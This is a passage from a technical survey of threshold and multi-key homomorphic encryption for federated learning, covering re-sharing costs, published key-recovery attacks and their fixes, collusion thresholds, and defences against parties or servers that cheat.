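The parties must also send the pieces over private channels, since anyone who reads the pieces sent to $t$ parties can compute the key. If the parties can communicate only through the aggregation server, they have to encrypt each piece for its recipient.

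Every party has to finish the re-sharing step before the scheme can tolerate its absence. Up to $N-t$ parties can then stay offline indefinitely. However, $t$ colluding parties can decrypt, whereas an n-of-n scheme would require all parties to collude.

### What re-sharing costs

Mouchet and colleagues added the method to Lattigo and timed it for 20 parties on one desktop processor. The table shows the computing time per party in milliseconds, excluding network delays.

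| Ring size and modulus | Key set-up, t = 7 | Key set-up, t = 19 | Partial decryption, t = 19 | Of which Lagrange weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192, 218 bits | 10.9 | 30.9 | 0.9 | under 0.1 |
| 16,384, 438 bits | 45.8 | 131.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 32,768, 881 bits | 169.8 | 488.6 | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Set-up took at most half a second, and the parties normally do it once. Each party's work grows with $N$ times $t$, so doubling both quadruples it. Each party also sends one polynomial to every other party. With 20 parties and the smallest ring, each party sends about 4 MB and receives about 4 MB. Afterwards a party can delete the pieces and keep only their sum, so its key share is a single polynomial however large the group is.

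A threshold below $N$ can save work even when everyone is online, because different subgroups can decrypt different ciphertexts. Mouchet and colleagues calculated the effect for *Poseidon*, the system described earlier that keeps the model encrypted throughout training and regularly needs the parties' help to refresh its ciphertexts. With ten parties, traffic fell from 644 MB to 286 MB per training step. In an experiment with the same network, creating the 623 keys that the server needs to rearrange encrypted values took 67 seconds with a 10-of-10 scheme and 35 seconds with $t = 3$. But the same party then regularly computes partial decryptions for different decryptor sets, which now looks risky.

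### Knowing the decryptor set in advance

The scheme of Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux is synchronous, meaning that every party knows the decryptor set before it computes its partial decryption. The parties can use a short round of messages to find out who is online and then choose $t$ of them. Each party multiplies its share by its Lagrange weight before it adds smudging noise, so the noise from different parties adds up.

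In an asynchronous scheme, a party responds without knowing who else will, so it can't compute its Lagrange weight. Whoever combines the partial decryptions has to apply the weights afterwards, which also multiplies the noise. Suppose parties 1 and 3 in the toy example respond with noise of 7 and 4. Their Lagrange weights are 3/2 and −1/2. Modulo 10007, 1/2 is 5004 because 2 × 5004 = 10008, which wraps around to 1, so the weights become 5005 and 5003. These weights still recover the key exactly, but they turn the small noise into 5012, and the total comes out as 62 instead of 12.

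The parties can prevent this by using only noise that is a multiple of the denominators. If they double the noise to 14 and 8, the halves disappear and the weighted noise is 21 − 4 = 17, which rounding removes. However, the common denominator grows very quickly with the number of parties. In a 2018 asynchronous scheme by Dan Boneh and colleagues, a trusted dealer shares the key and the parties multiply their noise by $(N!)^2$. According to Mouchet and colleagues, the modulus has to grow by a factor of roughly $(N!)^3$ to make room for this noise. For 20 parties that is about 183 extra bits, and a ring of 8,192 coefficients allows only 218 bits in total.

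Boneh and colleagues also proposed a version in which all the weights are 0 or 1. This keeps the noise small, but the number of polynomials in each party's key share grows faster than the fourth power of $N$. Passelègue, in *Concerning Lattice-Based Cryptography, and other matters*, considers such schemes impractical for as few as 100 parties.

Brakerski, Friedman and colleagues (2025) have since greatly reduced the overhead of asynchronous decryption. In *Threshold FHE with Efficient Asynchronous Decryption*, they argue that synchronous schemes make unrealistic demands on a network, because the chosen parties must be known in advance, remain available and agree on who belongs to the set. Their scheme adds $\tfrac{3}{4}N + t$ bits of overhead. In a group of 20 with $t = 14$, that would be 29 bits, which a project with a modulus of about 230 bits could probably accommodate.

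Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Lagrange-Based Threshold FHE with Smaller Modulus Overhead*, reduce the modulus overhead further by analysing the Lagrange weights more precisely. Passelègue, who worked on that paper, explains that the most efficient version uses powers of the ring's variable, $1, x, x^2, \dots$, as the public points instead of 1, 2, 3. The factor that clears the denominators is then only the smallest power of two at least as large as $t$. With 512 parties and $t = 256$, the 2018 scheme needs 9,016 extra bits, the scheme of Brakerski and colleagues 640, and the new one 438. With $t = 500$, the figures are 8,404, 884 and 86. Passelègue also reports that the analysis by Brakerski and colleagues doesn't quite match their construction, because it computes the weights in a different number system.

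Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Revisiting Shamir Secret Sharing for Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, also choose the points differently to keep the denominators small. In their tests, each step of the scheme took less than 0.2 seconds for 64 parties.

For most federated learning projects, a synchronous scheme seems the natural choice, since the server already communicates with the parties and can tell them who is online. Asynchronous schemes have larger ciphertexts, so they are worth using mainly where parties disconnect so often that any list of participants is soon out of date.

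### A flaw in the 2018 proof

The 2018 scheme also had a security problem. In *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing* (2024), Cho, Kim and Lee found that the security proof for Boneh and colleagues' version with Shamir sharing has a significant flaw because it leaves out a Lagrange weight in front of an error term.

Someone who holds $t-1$ key shares and sees one more partial decryption can subtract everything they know, leaving a whole number that is the sum of the ciphertext's error and the last party's smudging noise, each multiplied by a known factor. The proof relied on the noise being far larger than the error. But if the noise is always multiplied by 100, for example, the last two digits of the sum depend only on the error, however large the noise is.

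Cho and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover the errors this way and, with enough of them, the full secret key, in polynomial time and with probability at least one half. The attack works only for some combinations of $t$, $N$ and error size, but the original proof allowed those combinations.

Multiplying the ciphertext's error by $(N!)^4$ instead of $(N!)^2$ repairs the proof. Cho and colleagues argue that the repaired scheme would still be insecure if built with OpenFHE, HElib or SEAL, because these libraries add encrypted values by simply adding the ciphertexts. They recommend refreshing the error after every addition, which would considerably slow federated averaging, since the server only adds. Kim, Lee and colleagues avoid the special form of error that the 2018 scheme required, so their scheme also works with ordinary ciphertexts.

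This flaw doesn't affect the synchronous scheme of Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux, where the parties apply the Lagrange weights before adding noise. That scheme has a different weakness when a decryption fails halfway.

### Trying again after a failed decryption

A party can crash after the group has chosen it as a decryptor but before its partial decryption arrives. The others' partial decryptions then can't be combined to recover the total, because their Lagrange weights were computed for a group that included the missing party. The obvious remedy is to set a time limit, replace the missing party and ask everyone in the new group for a partial decryption.

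Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux warned that decrypting the same ciphertext more than once is insecure. A party that answers twice reveals the same secret product with two different noise values, and averaging the answers reduces the noise. Averaging alone would hardly threaten a scheme with proper smudging noise. If the noise is $2^{64}$ times as large as the ciphertext's error, an attacker would need about $2^{128}$ answers to reduce it to the size of that error. But the security proof covers only one answer per ciphertext, so it doesn't guarantee that retries are safe.

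They solve this by re-randomising the ciphertext before trying again. Anyone can do this by adding a fresh encryption of zero, which changes the ciphertext but not the message. In the toy example, one encryption of zero under the collective public key is (−1233, 1235). Adding it to the encrypted total (−32, 1236) gives (−1265, 2471). With the full key, 1, this decrypts to 2471 − 1265 = 1206, so the total is still 12. The parties now multiply their shares by 2471 instead of 1236, so their new answers are no longer noisy copies of the old ones.

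In *Helium* (2024), Mouchet, Chatel and colleagues worked out how a system could retry automatically, and identified two dangerous situations. Helium is a framework for joint computation among weak devices with unreliable connections. A server coordinates the parties and adds up their contributions.

A party may crash while sending its partial decryption, reconnect and compute it again with new noise. To prevent this, Helium derives the noise from a private seed, which the party keeps in permanent storage, and a description of the task and the decryptor set. A party that restarts in the middle of a task then produces the same message, so nobody gets a second copy with different noise.

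In the other situation, the server retries with a different decryptor set. The party's Lagrange weight changes, but it is public, so an attacker can still detect a relation between the old and new answers. Helium re-randomises the ciphertext for every new set by adding an encryption of zero. The parties compute this encryption themselves from a shared public seed, so the server doesn't have to send a new ciphertext.

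Mouchet and colleagues tested Helium with 30 simulated parties on 100 Mbit/s connections. At 40 failures a minute, with each party returning after 20 seconds on average, about 13 of the 30 would be offline at any time. The system still multiplied an encrypted 512 × 512 matrix by a vector 8.3 times per second. These tests measured speed and availability, while the security of the retries relied on the argument that each retry was unrelated to the one before.

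### The 2026 attack

That argument turned out to be wrong. *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, 2026) describes efficient key-recovery attacks on both the 2023 scheme and Helium. The attack on Helium works even though Helium re-randomises the ciphertext for each new decryptor set.

The attacker may hold up to $t-1$ key shares and see ordinary ciphertexts, as well as partial decryptions that an honest party computed for different decryptor sets. A group produces such partial decryptions in normal operation when it replaces missing members, and Passelègue concludes that Helium, contrary to its designers' claim, does not protect the key when parties come and go. According to Largillier and colleagues, the attacker combines partial decryptions from different decryptor sets to cancel the smudging noise. The attacker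 then recovers key shares with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders after several divisions.

The 2023 scheme and Helium had no formal security definition for the synchronous setting, which may explain why the weakness went unnoticed. Passelègue notes that one earlier definition for this setting gave only a very weak guarantee. Colin de Verdière and colleagues propose a weak and a strong definition. Under the weak one, the decryptor set only makes decryption more efficient, and any $t$ partial decryptions of a ciphertext may reveal its message, even if the parties computed them for different sets. Under the strong one, partial decryptions reveal the message only if all $t$ members of the same set have contributed. The attacks break the older schemes even under the weak definition.

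### Masking the partial decryptions

Colin de Verdière and colleagues repair the scheme by adding masks to the partial decryptions. Unlike the masks described earlier, these don't hide the updates, so nobody has to reconstruct them when a party drops out.

Each pair of parties $i$ and $j$ shares two secret keys, $k_{ij}$ and $k_{ji}$. A pseudorandom function $F$ turns a key and some public data into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. For the decryptor set $D$ and the ciphertext $c$, party $i$ computes the mask

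$$r_i = \sum_{j \in D} \bigl( F(k_{ij}; D, c) - F(k_{ji}; D, c) \bigr)$$

and adds it to its partial decryption:

$$h_i = c_1 \ell_i \tilde s_i + \eta_i + r_i .$$

Each value of $F$ is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel when all members of $D$ contribute. Suppose $F$ gives parties 1 and 2 in the toy example 4000 for one of their keys and 1500 for the other. Party 1 adds the difference, 2500, to its partial decryption and gets 694 + 2500 = 3194. Party 2 subtracts 2500 from its own and gets 544 − 2500 = −1956. The sum is still 1238.

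If party 2 never answers, party 1's message remains hidden behind a mask that only those two can compute. Party 1 can then decrypt the same ciphertext with party 3, using a new mask unrelated to the old one. If an attacker controls $t-1$ parties and obtains an honest party's partial decryption for a set that includes another honest party, the attacker learns nothing from it until that other party answers too. According to Passelègue, the masked scheme satisfies the strong definition, provided that the encryption scheme and the pseudorandom function are secure and the smudging noise is large enough.

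The masks require little storage and computation. Each party stores $2(N-1)$ extra keys, about 600 bytes in a group of 20, which is far less than its key share. Passelègue estimates that computing the masks for one partial decryption takes about $2N$ milliseconds on one processor thread. With 16 parties and 100 ciphertexts per round, as in the benchmark by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, this would add about 3 seconds per round. The true figure would probably be lower, because the estimate assumes a ring four times as large as the benchmark's.

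In Passelègue's description, one key generation procedure distributes both the mask keys and the key shares. Only two parties need each mask key, so in a group without a dealer, each pair could presumably agree on its keys over the private channels that re-sharing already requires.

### Making new keys every round

Largillier and colleagues chose another defence against the 2026 attack for their genomics system, MOSAIC-FL. It uses the 2023 scheme with CKKS, and each client can collect everyone else's partial decryptions. The clients repeat the whole key set-up, including the re-sharing, in every round, so partial decryptions from different rounds come from unrelated key shares.

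They describe the overhead as negligible compared with training and communication. That is plausible for a small group, since Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux measured well under a second of computing per party. With four clients and $t = 3$, a round for a small image classifier took 17.3 seconds, compared with 10.6 without encryption. A round for a larger model that classifies breast cancers took 167 seconds, compared with 159. Encrypted communication slowed as the group grew, reaching 14.2 seconds per round with 16 clients and $t = 9$.

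New keys protect one round from another, but a decryption can also fail within a round. If the clients then retry with a different decryptor set, they send partial decryptions for two sets under the same key, which the attack exploits. They could avoid this by generating another key and re-encrypting all their updates, but that would use up most of the time that a $t$-of-$N$ scheme saves. Largillier and colleagues don't say how MOSAIC-FL handles such a retry.

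MOSAIC-FL offers two ways to choose the decryptor set. It can take the first $t$ clients that report ready in each round, or use the same $t$ clients throughout the project. A fixed set never produces partial decryptions for different sets, but if one of its members goes offline, the total stays encrypted until that member returns. (The paper's formulas apply the Lagrange weights only when a client combines the partial decryptions. With some decryptor sets this would inflate the noise as in an asynchronous scheme, whereas the 2023 scheme applies the weights first.)

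Renewing the keys also requires every client that is supposed to hold a key share to take part in the re-sharing at the start of a round, so a client that drops out during set-up delays the others. They can restart without it, but it then has no key share for that round.

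## How many colluding parties does it take to read someone's update?

With a $t$-of-$N$ key, any $t$ key holders who pool their shares with the aggregation server can read every update it has received, while $t-1$ cannot. If the parties also see the total, all but one of them can subtract their own updates from it to recover the remaining party's update, and no key can prevent this. In both cases, the colluding parties can follow the protocol during training and combine what they know afterwards.

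### What the server and t − 1 key holders can learn

The server holds every encrypted update, but without key shares it can't tell them from random numbers. It knows who took part in each round and often how much data each party has. In *HE-OFT*, for example, each client's number of training examples is public. If the parties send the server their partial decryptions, it can also read the total of the updates.

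The key holders have key shares but normally never see each other's ciphertexts, because the server sends them only the encrypted total to decrypt. Reading a single update therefore takes enough key shares and that update's ciphertext, which must either come from the server or be intercepted during upload.

In the 2-of-3 version of the toy example, party 1 holds the key share 61. If it colludes with the server, the two know only one point on the line, which reveals nothing about the key. Party 1 also knows the pieces that the others sent it during re-sharing, 19 and 31, but each lies on a different unknown line and also reveals nothing about the key. This protection holds only in schemes that prevent the attacks on small smudging noise and on changing decryptor sets.

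Ma, Naas and colleagues (2022) showed in *Privacy-preserving federated learning based on multi-key homomorphic encryption* that, in the n-of-n case, $N-1$ parties who apply their shares to the last party's ciphertext get an encryption of that party's update under its secret alone. In the toy example, parties 1 and 3 both have the secret 1, and party 2's ciphertext is (1733, −1235). Parties 1 and 3 can compute 1733 − 2 × 1235 = −737, but the pair (−737, −1235) is still encrypted under party 2's secret. With real parameters, reading the update from this pair is as hard as breaking any ordinary ciphertext.

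### What t key holders can read

If parties 1 and 2 in the 2-of-3 scheme collude with the server, their shares give the full key, 2 × 61 − 121 = 1. The server has kept party 3's ciphertext, (−834, 1236), so the colluders can compute −834 + 1236 = 402, which rounds to 400 and decodes to party 3's update, 4. They need no further message from party 3, which has no way of noticing.

The recovered key decrypts every ciphertext made under the same collective public key. In a project with four sites and 250 rounds, like the Swedish one, that would be 1,000 updates. A long series of updates also reveals more than one update. *HE-OFT* cites an attack that tests whether a given record was in a client's training data. Using the client's updates from many rounds, the attack identified 25.3% of the training records and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other records, compared with 0.18% of training records identified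 from a single snapshot.

An attacker can collect the $t$ shares over time, because a stolen share keeps working until the key changes. The security proofs in Mouchet et al. and *HE-OFT* assume that the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, so they don't cover an attacker who picks targets along the way.

Largillier and colleagues use new keys in every round to defend against a different attack. New keys would also limit the damage from collusion if every party deletes its old share, because parties that begin to collude in round 200 could not read updates from earlier rounds. They don't help against parties that collude from the start and keep their old shares.

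### Choosing t for twenty parties

Mouchet and colleagues timed their scheme with 20 parties and thresholds of 7, 14 and 19. The table compares these with an n-of-n scheme. The last column assumes, as before, that each key holder is online 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| t | Absent key holders it survives | Colluding key holders it resists | Rounds with too few key holders online |
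|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 | 6 | practically none |
| 14 | 6 | 13 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 19 | 1 | 18 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 19 | 64% |

The second and third columns add up to 19, or $N-1$, in every row. Raising $t$ by one lets the scheme resist one more colluder but tolerate one fewer absence. No choice of $t$ avoids this trade-off, because decryption takes the same number of parties whether or not it is legitimate. If 14 hospitals can decrypt the total while six are offline, the same 14 can decrypt a single update without the other six knowing, even when those six are online.

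A group therefore has to estimate two numbers, the most key holders that might collude, $c$, and the most that might be absent at once, $a$. The threshold must then satisfy

$$c + 1 \le t \le N - a .$$

If $N = 20$ hospitals expect at most $c = 5$ colluders and $a = 3$ absences, any threshold $t$ from 6 to 17 works. The upper end seems better, since a missed decryption only delays a round, whereas nobody can take back a leaked update. If $c + a$ reaches $N$, no threshold works, and the group needs other key holders.

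Hospitals with the same owner or IT contractor may collude as a group, so seven of them should count as seven potential colluders, enough on their own to defeat a threshold of 7. Hospitals can also be absent in groups, for example when several depend on one data centre, and the percentages in the table are then too optimistic.

### Subtracting from the total

In the toy example, the total is 12. If parties 1 and 3 collude, they know they contributed 3 and 4, so party 2 must have contributed 12 − 3 − 4 = 5. If parties 1 and 2 collude instead, they find that party 3's update is 12 − 3 − 5 = 4. The colluding parties need only the total, which the protocol gives them, and not key shares or help from the server.

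This changes how to read the last row of the table. With $t = 20$, 19 colluders cannot recover the key, but they can read the last party's update by subtraction. With $t = 19$, they could also recover the key and decrypt the update directly. Under either threshold, 18 colluders can learn only the sum of the other two updates. If every party contributes in every round and sees the totals, a 20-of-20 scheme therefore protects updates no better than a 19-of-20 scheme, which can still decrypt when one party is absent.

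Ma and colleagues designed their scheme, xMK-CKKS, to resist the server and fewer than $N-1$ colluding parties, because $N-1$ parties could subtract their own updates from the total to get the remaining party's update. Combined updates can also reveal training data. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues could recover most of the training sentences from the combined update of four other parties. Ma and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that two honest parties are not at risk because the colluders learn only the sum of their updates. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) describes the other clients' contributions as the mask that hides each client. Unlike a random cryptographic mask, another party's update follows patterns, and an attacker may be able to guess part of it.

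*HE-OFT* never decrypts a total, so colluding parties can't subtract their own contributions from it. It also keeps the number of training examples in each class encrypted. If 20 hospitals published that they had 57 patients with a rare disease between them, 19 hospitals that together have 45 of the patients could work out that the last one has 12. The server needs these counts to compute averages, so it divides under encryption, which makes the calculation more complicated.

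Even so, the clients eventually receive predictions from the hidden model, and each prediction reveals a little about it. *HE-OFT* returns only labels and limits the number of queries per client, but according to its security analysis, clients could still reconstruct the model's final layer with enough queries. Colluding clients could pool their queries to get past the per-client limit.

### Totals that differ by one party

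Two totals that differ by one party can reveal as much as $N-1$ colluders can, so a group that restarts a round after a dropout must never decrypt both the old total and the new one. Repeated rounds can reveal updates even if no two totals differ by exactly one party, for example when the three toy updates stay the same and a different party is absent in each round.

| Absent party | Total of the other two |
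|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 |

The three totals add up to 24, which counts every update twice, so the three updates sum to 12. Subtracting each total from 12 gives the individual updates, 3, 5 and 4. With more parties, each round gives one linear equation, and a computer can solve the system once there are enough different rounds.

*Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) describes an attack of this kind on secure aggregation. The server infers who took part in each round from the totals and from records of how often each user participates, then recovers individual updates. With a collective public key, the server would not need to infer participation, because it sees who uploads a ciphertext.

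In practice, updates change from round to round. *SRATTA* (2023) notes that separating totals in this way requires each client's update to stay constant or nearly constant while the participants vary. Neither condition holds in the setting that *SRATTA* studies, where the same clients take part every time and each may train on only a small part of its data per step. Four hospitals that all join every round are also safe from this attack. A large group in which a few parties are missing each time is more exposed, particularly if the parties send complete weights, which probably change little towards the end of training.

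The remedy is to control whose updates go into each total. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports that Jinhyun So and colleagues showed how totals leak over many rounds when participation varies, and proposed a way to choose participants that accounts for the leak. A simple rule is to form fixed subgroups whose members all take part or all stay out, so that no combination of totals isolates one member's update.

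Subtraction also threatens schemes that hide updates with random masks. MicroSecAgg, a secure aggregation protocol, saves communication by giving each user one mask for the whole project. If a user's updates in two rounds are 4 and 6 and the mask is 50, the masked values are 54 and 56, and their difference is the change in the update. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) reported this flaw and proposed a new mask for every round. In the protocol as the paper describes it, however, users send their masked values only as exponents, so an attacker would first have to obtain the values. Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem because each encryption uses fresh randomness, and the difference between two ciphertexts is another ciphertext.

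### How large a group must be

Once a total is decrypted, each update in it is hidden only by the others, so a project needs a minimum number of contributions before anyone decrypts. The key holders can enforce this minimum by refusing to send partial decryptions for smaller groups, provided they can trust the server's count of the updates it added.

Colluders can subtract their own updates from a total, so those updates don't help hide anyone else's. The minimum number of contributions must account for this. To guarantee at least three honest updates in every total with up to four colluders, a project must set the minimum at seven.

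*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi et al., 2025) applies this rule to every number in the update. Many updates are sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero or nearly so. Even if every round must include at least 100 clients, when only one of them has a non-zero value in a certain position, the total in that position is exactly that client's value.

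Their protocol uses masks instead of homomorphic encryption and works as follows.

1. Each client adds extra masks to the non-zero entries of its update and reports where these entries are. It shares the masks with a separate group of users, the decryptors.
2. The server adds up the masked updates and passes the reported positions on to the decryptors.
3. For each position, the decryptors count the clients that reported a non-zero value. They release the masks for that position only if the count is high enough.

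Colluding clients could falsely report non-zero values to push the count up. If the total should stay hidden unless at least $k$ honest clients contributed, and up to a fraction $\eta$ of the $n$ clients may collude, the decryptors therefore have to use the higher threshold

$$k' = \lfloor \eta n \rfloor + k .$$

With 256 clients, of whom 10% may collude, and $k = 3$, the threshold is 25 + 3 = 28. This threshold also prevents the server from recovering some harmless totals, such as those with 27 honest contributors.

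To save computation, Suimon and colleagues protect only selected fully connected layers, which make up 5 to 40% of the update depending on the model. The server and the decryptors also learn which entries of each client's update were non-zero, which can reveal something about the client's data.

The decryptors themselves may drop out or collude, and the limits on this are tighter than in the table for 20 parties. Suimon and colleagues require dropouts and colluders together to make up less than a third of the decryptors, or at most 13 out of 40. With a threshold key and a server that follows the protocol, 40 key holders could tolerate any combination of up to 39 dropouts and colluders. The stricter limit is necessary because they allow for a server that lies, for instance by reporting honest decryptors as missing.

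### When nobody has to collude

Multi-key encryption gives each party its own key pair. One widely used version leaks individual updates even when everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes, although the approach seems at first to offer the strongest protection against collusion.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, examined a family of multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS that they call CDKS. Each party encrypts its update under its own public key. The server adds up the first halves of the ciphertexts but keeps the second halves separate, since each needs a different secret key. Party $i$ therefore computes its partial decryption from its own second half alone:

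$$\nu_i = c_{1,i}\, s_i + \eta_i .$$

The server already has that party's first half, $c_{0,i}$, and $c_{0,i} + \nu_i$ is the party's update plus a small error.

Suppose party 2 in the toy example encrypts its update of 5 under its own public key, (1233, 1234), and sends (−732, −1235). Its secret is −1, so with noise of −5 its partial decryption is 1235 − 5 = 1230. The server computes −732 + 1230 = 498, rounds it to 500, and recovers the update of 5. Noise large enough to hide the update would also ruin the total.

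With a collective public key, the parties compute their partial decryptions from the sum of the second halves of all the ciphertexts, so these partial decryptions can decrypt only the total. In the earlier example, the server got a meaningless 30 when it tried them on party 2's ciphertext.

Ma and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that in this multi-key version of CKKS, the server could decrypt individual updates if the parties sent it their partial decryptions. The devices could add up the partial decryptions, or the first halves, among themselves, but individual updates would leak again if some devices colluded with the server. Ma and colleagues' scheme, xMK-CKKS, instead adds up the parties' public keys. Despite the "multi-key" in its name, it therefore works like the n-of-n schemes described earlier, and new parties cannot join without a new key.

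Wu and colleagues kept the separate keys and added masks that cancel in the total. Along with its update, each party uploads an encryption of a random value $r$ and an encryption of zero that uses $r$ as its randomness. From these and the public keys, the server can shift one party's part of the decryption by $r(b' - b)$ and another's by $r(b - b')$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the first halves of the two parties' public keys. If party 1 in the toy example draws $r = 1$, its part moves by 1233 + 1232 = 2465 and party 2's by −2465. The sum is unchanged, but neither part reveals an update any more. The server first splits $b' - b$ into small digits so that multiplying by it doesn't inflate the errors. The repaired scheme, SMHE, takes less than twice the running time and traffic of the original.

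The SMHE proof covers a semi-honest observer who sees all the messages but holds no party's secret key, so it doesn't establish how many colluding parties SMHE resists. In the federated learning protocol, the masks link each client only to its two neighbours in the order the server adds the updates. A proof against collusion would have to cover neighbours who work with the server.

Even without leaks, a multi-key scheme resists $N-1$ colluders only as well as an n-of-n scheme does. The colluders can still subtract their own updates from the decrypted total to recover the remaining one, and one missing party can block decryption. Zhao (2022) adds in *Skefl* that the best-known scheme needs more computation as the number of clients grows, which makes it impractical for millions of phones.

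### How papers state the assumption

Claims about collusion are hard to compare because papers count different things. Ma and colleagues claim that xMK-CKKS, in a group of 20, resists collusion between the server and 18 devices. This figure depends on the smudging noise as well as the number of parties. They draw that noise from the same distribution as the encryption errors, with a standard deviation of 3.2, which was also Lattigo's default when Checri and colleagues recovered a key from five key holders.

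*HE-OFT* remains secure if the server colludes with up to $t-1$ clients. Its implementation sets $t = N$, so with 20 clients it would withstand collusion with 19 of them. The twentieth key holder does add protection here, because *HE-OFT* releases no total from which the other 19 could subtract their contributions.

In *Skefl*, all clients share one secret key, as in the designs from IBM and NVIDIA, so a single colluding client could decrypt any complete ciphertext. Each client therefore splits its encrypted update into pieces, one more than the number of possible colluders, and sends all but one to other clients. Zhao assumes that fewer than half of the clients collude with the server. With 20 clients, that means at most nine colluders, so the clients exchange 180 encrypted pieces per round before the server receives anything.

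In *PoCoFL* (2026), a framework for checking that federated learning complies with agreed policies, several aggregators, rather than the clients, hold the key shares. No aggregator sees an individual update as long as the number colluding is below the decryption threshold. The prototype has three aggregators and needs all three to decrypt, so it tolerates two colluders.

Other papers assume that participants don't collude. Largillier and colleagues do so in their security model, although the threshold scheme they use would tolerate $t-1$ colluders if its other conditions hold. Without collusion, even a single shared key could be secure. *SenseCrypt* (2025), which encrypts only the most sensitive parameters, assumes that clients never give their private keys to the server or to each other. An appendix addresses collusion between clients by dividing key distribution and decryption between two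 servers.

*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that clients may collude with each other but not with the server. Its reasoning is that large, heavily regulated organisations usually run the servers in large projects, whereas the clients may be anonymous. The assumption is plausible for a project with thousands of phones, but less so for four hospitals that know each other and hire an outside company to run the server.

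An appendix extends the analysis to a server that colludes with all clients but one. The formal guarantee for the paper's baseline, which relies on differential privacy alone, stays the same. The server selects the participants for each round, so it can tell the colluding clients whose update they are looking at, but they gain nothing else from it.

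## What if the server or a party breaks the rules?

Most threshold schemes for federated learning protect the updates only if everyone follows the protocol. A dishonest server can send the key holders one party's encrypted update in place of the total, and they will decrypt it without noticing. A dishonest party can rig the public key or falsify the result. Cryptographers have published checks against each of these attacks, but some take far more computing time than the encryption itself, and many only let honest parties detect the cheating and stop.

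The thesis *Thwarting Malicious Adversaries in Homomorphic Encryption Pipelines* notes that many practical systems built on homomorphic encryption consider only honest-but-curious participants. Cheating can threaten confidentiality (nobody reads an individual update), correctness (the decrypted total is the true one) or availability (the parties get a total at all), and a defense that protects one of these often doesn't protect the others.

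### Rigging the public key

In the key generation protocol of Mouchet and colleagues, each party publishes one value, and the sum is the collective public key. A party that publishes last can choose its value to cancel out the others. Suppose party 2 in the toy example waits until it sees the other two values, −1232 and −1233, which add up to −2465. It has its own private key pair, with the secret −1 and the public value 1233, so it publishes 1233 + 2465 = 3698. The sum is now 1233, and party 2 alone can decrypt everything encrypted under the collective key.

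One remedy is to make every party commit to its value first. Each party publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of the value, and reveals the value only after all the hashes have arrived, so Party 2 has to choose its value before it sees the others.

Another remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each party proves that its value has the form $-p_1 s_i + e_i$ with a small secret and a small error. Party 2 can't do this for 3698, because the secrets −1, 0 and 1 would require errors of 2464, 3698 and 4932, which are all too large. *PELTA* (2023) provides such proofs for multiparty lattice encryption and, according to its abstract, is one to two orders of magnitude faster than earlier techniques.

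Commitments don't prevent a subtler attack on Pedersen's protocol for ElGamal keys. In the earlier example, the parties publish 8, 9 and 13, and the key is 16 modulo 23. Without party 3, it would be 8 × 9 = 72, which is 3 modulo 23. Suppose party 3 and another party are accomplices. They can look at both possible keys and then decide whether party 3 should get itself excluded, for example by failing a check on purpose. They can choose only between these two keys, but that is enough to bias the result. A property that half of all keys have, such as being even, then turns up about three quarters of the time.

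Rosario Gennaro and colleagues pointed out this bias in 1999 and designed a protocol without it. The parties first share their secrets using commitments that reveal nothing about the public values. They then agree on whose contributions count before anyone publishes $g^{x_i}$. If a party refuses to publish its value, the others reconstruct its secret from the pieces they hold, so leaving no longer changes the key. The protocol requires extra communication and an honest majority.

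The bias is not always harmful. In *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) proved that Pedersen's protocol is good enough for some systems whose security reduces to the discrete logarithm problem, such as threshold Schnorr signatures. ElGamal encryption relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem instead, so a federated learning project that uses it can't apply that proof directly.

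Katz notes in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most synchronous protocols for discrete-logarithm keys let a single corrupted party either bias the key or prevent the group from creating one. He also proves that no protocol with a single round of messages can produce an unbiased key, whatever the parties set up beforehand. His theorem doesn't cover lattice keys, but the one-round lattice protocol has the same weakness, because a party can always wait to see the others' messages before sending its own.

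### False key shares

A dishonest party can also send wrong pieces during re-sharing. In the 2-of-3 example, party 2 should send party 3 the piece 59. If it sends 61 instead, party 3's key share becomes 183 instead of 181. Parties 1 and 2 can still decrypt correctly, but parties 2 and 3 compute a full key of 3 × 121 − 2 × 183 = −3 instead of 1. The group may discover the error only when party 1 is offline, and it won't know which party caused it.

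Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. The sender publishes commitments to the coefficients of its polynomial, and each receiver checks its piece against them, as in the ElGamal example with the numbers 8 and 2. The check also works for lattice keys because the re-sharing pieces lie exactly on a polynomial, without random error. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) points out that verifiable secret sharing catches both a dealer who hands out wrong shares and key holders who later submit false ones.

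*Mario* (Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu) applies the method to a system in which several servers hold the key shares and any number of clients send encrypted updates. Each server must check every coefficient of its key share. With 10 servers and $t = 6$, creating the shares took 0.12 seconds and checking them took 4.9 seconds. With 30 servers and $t = 16$, the times were 0.46 and 13.1 seconds. The servers do this only once, so these times are tolerable.

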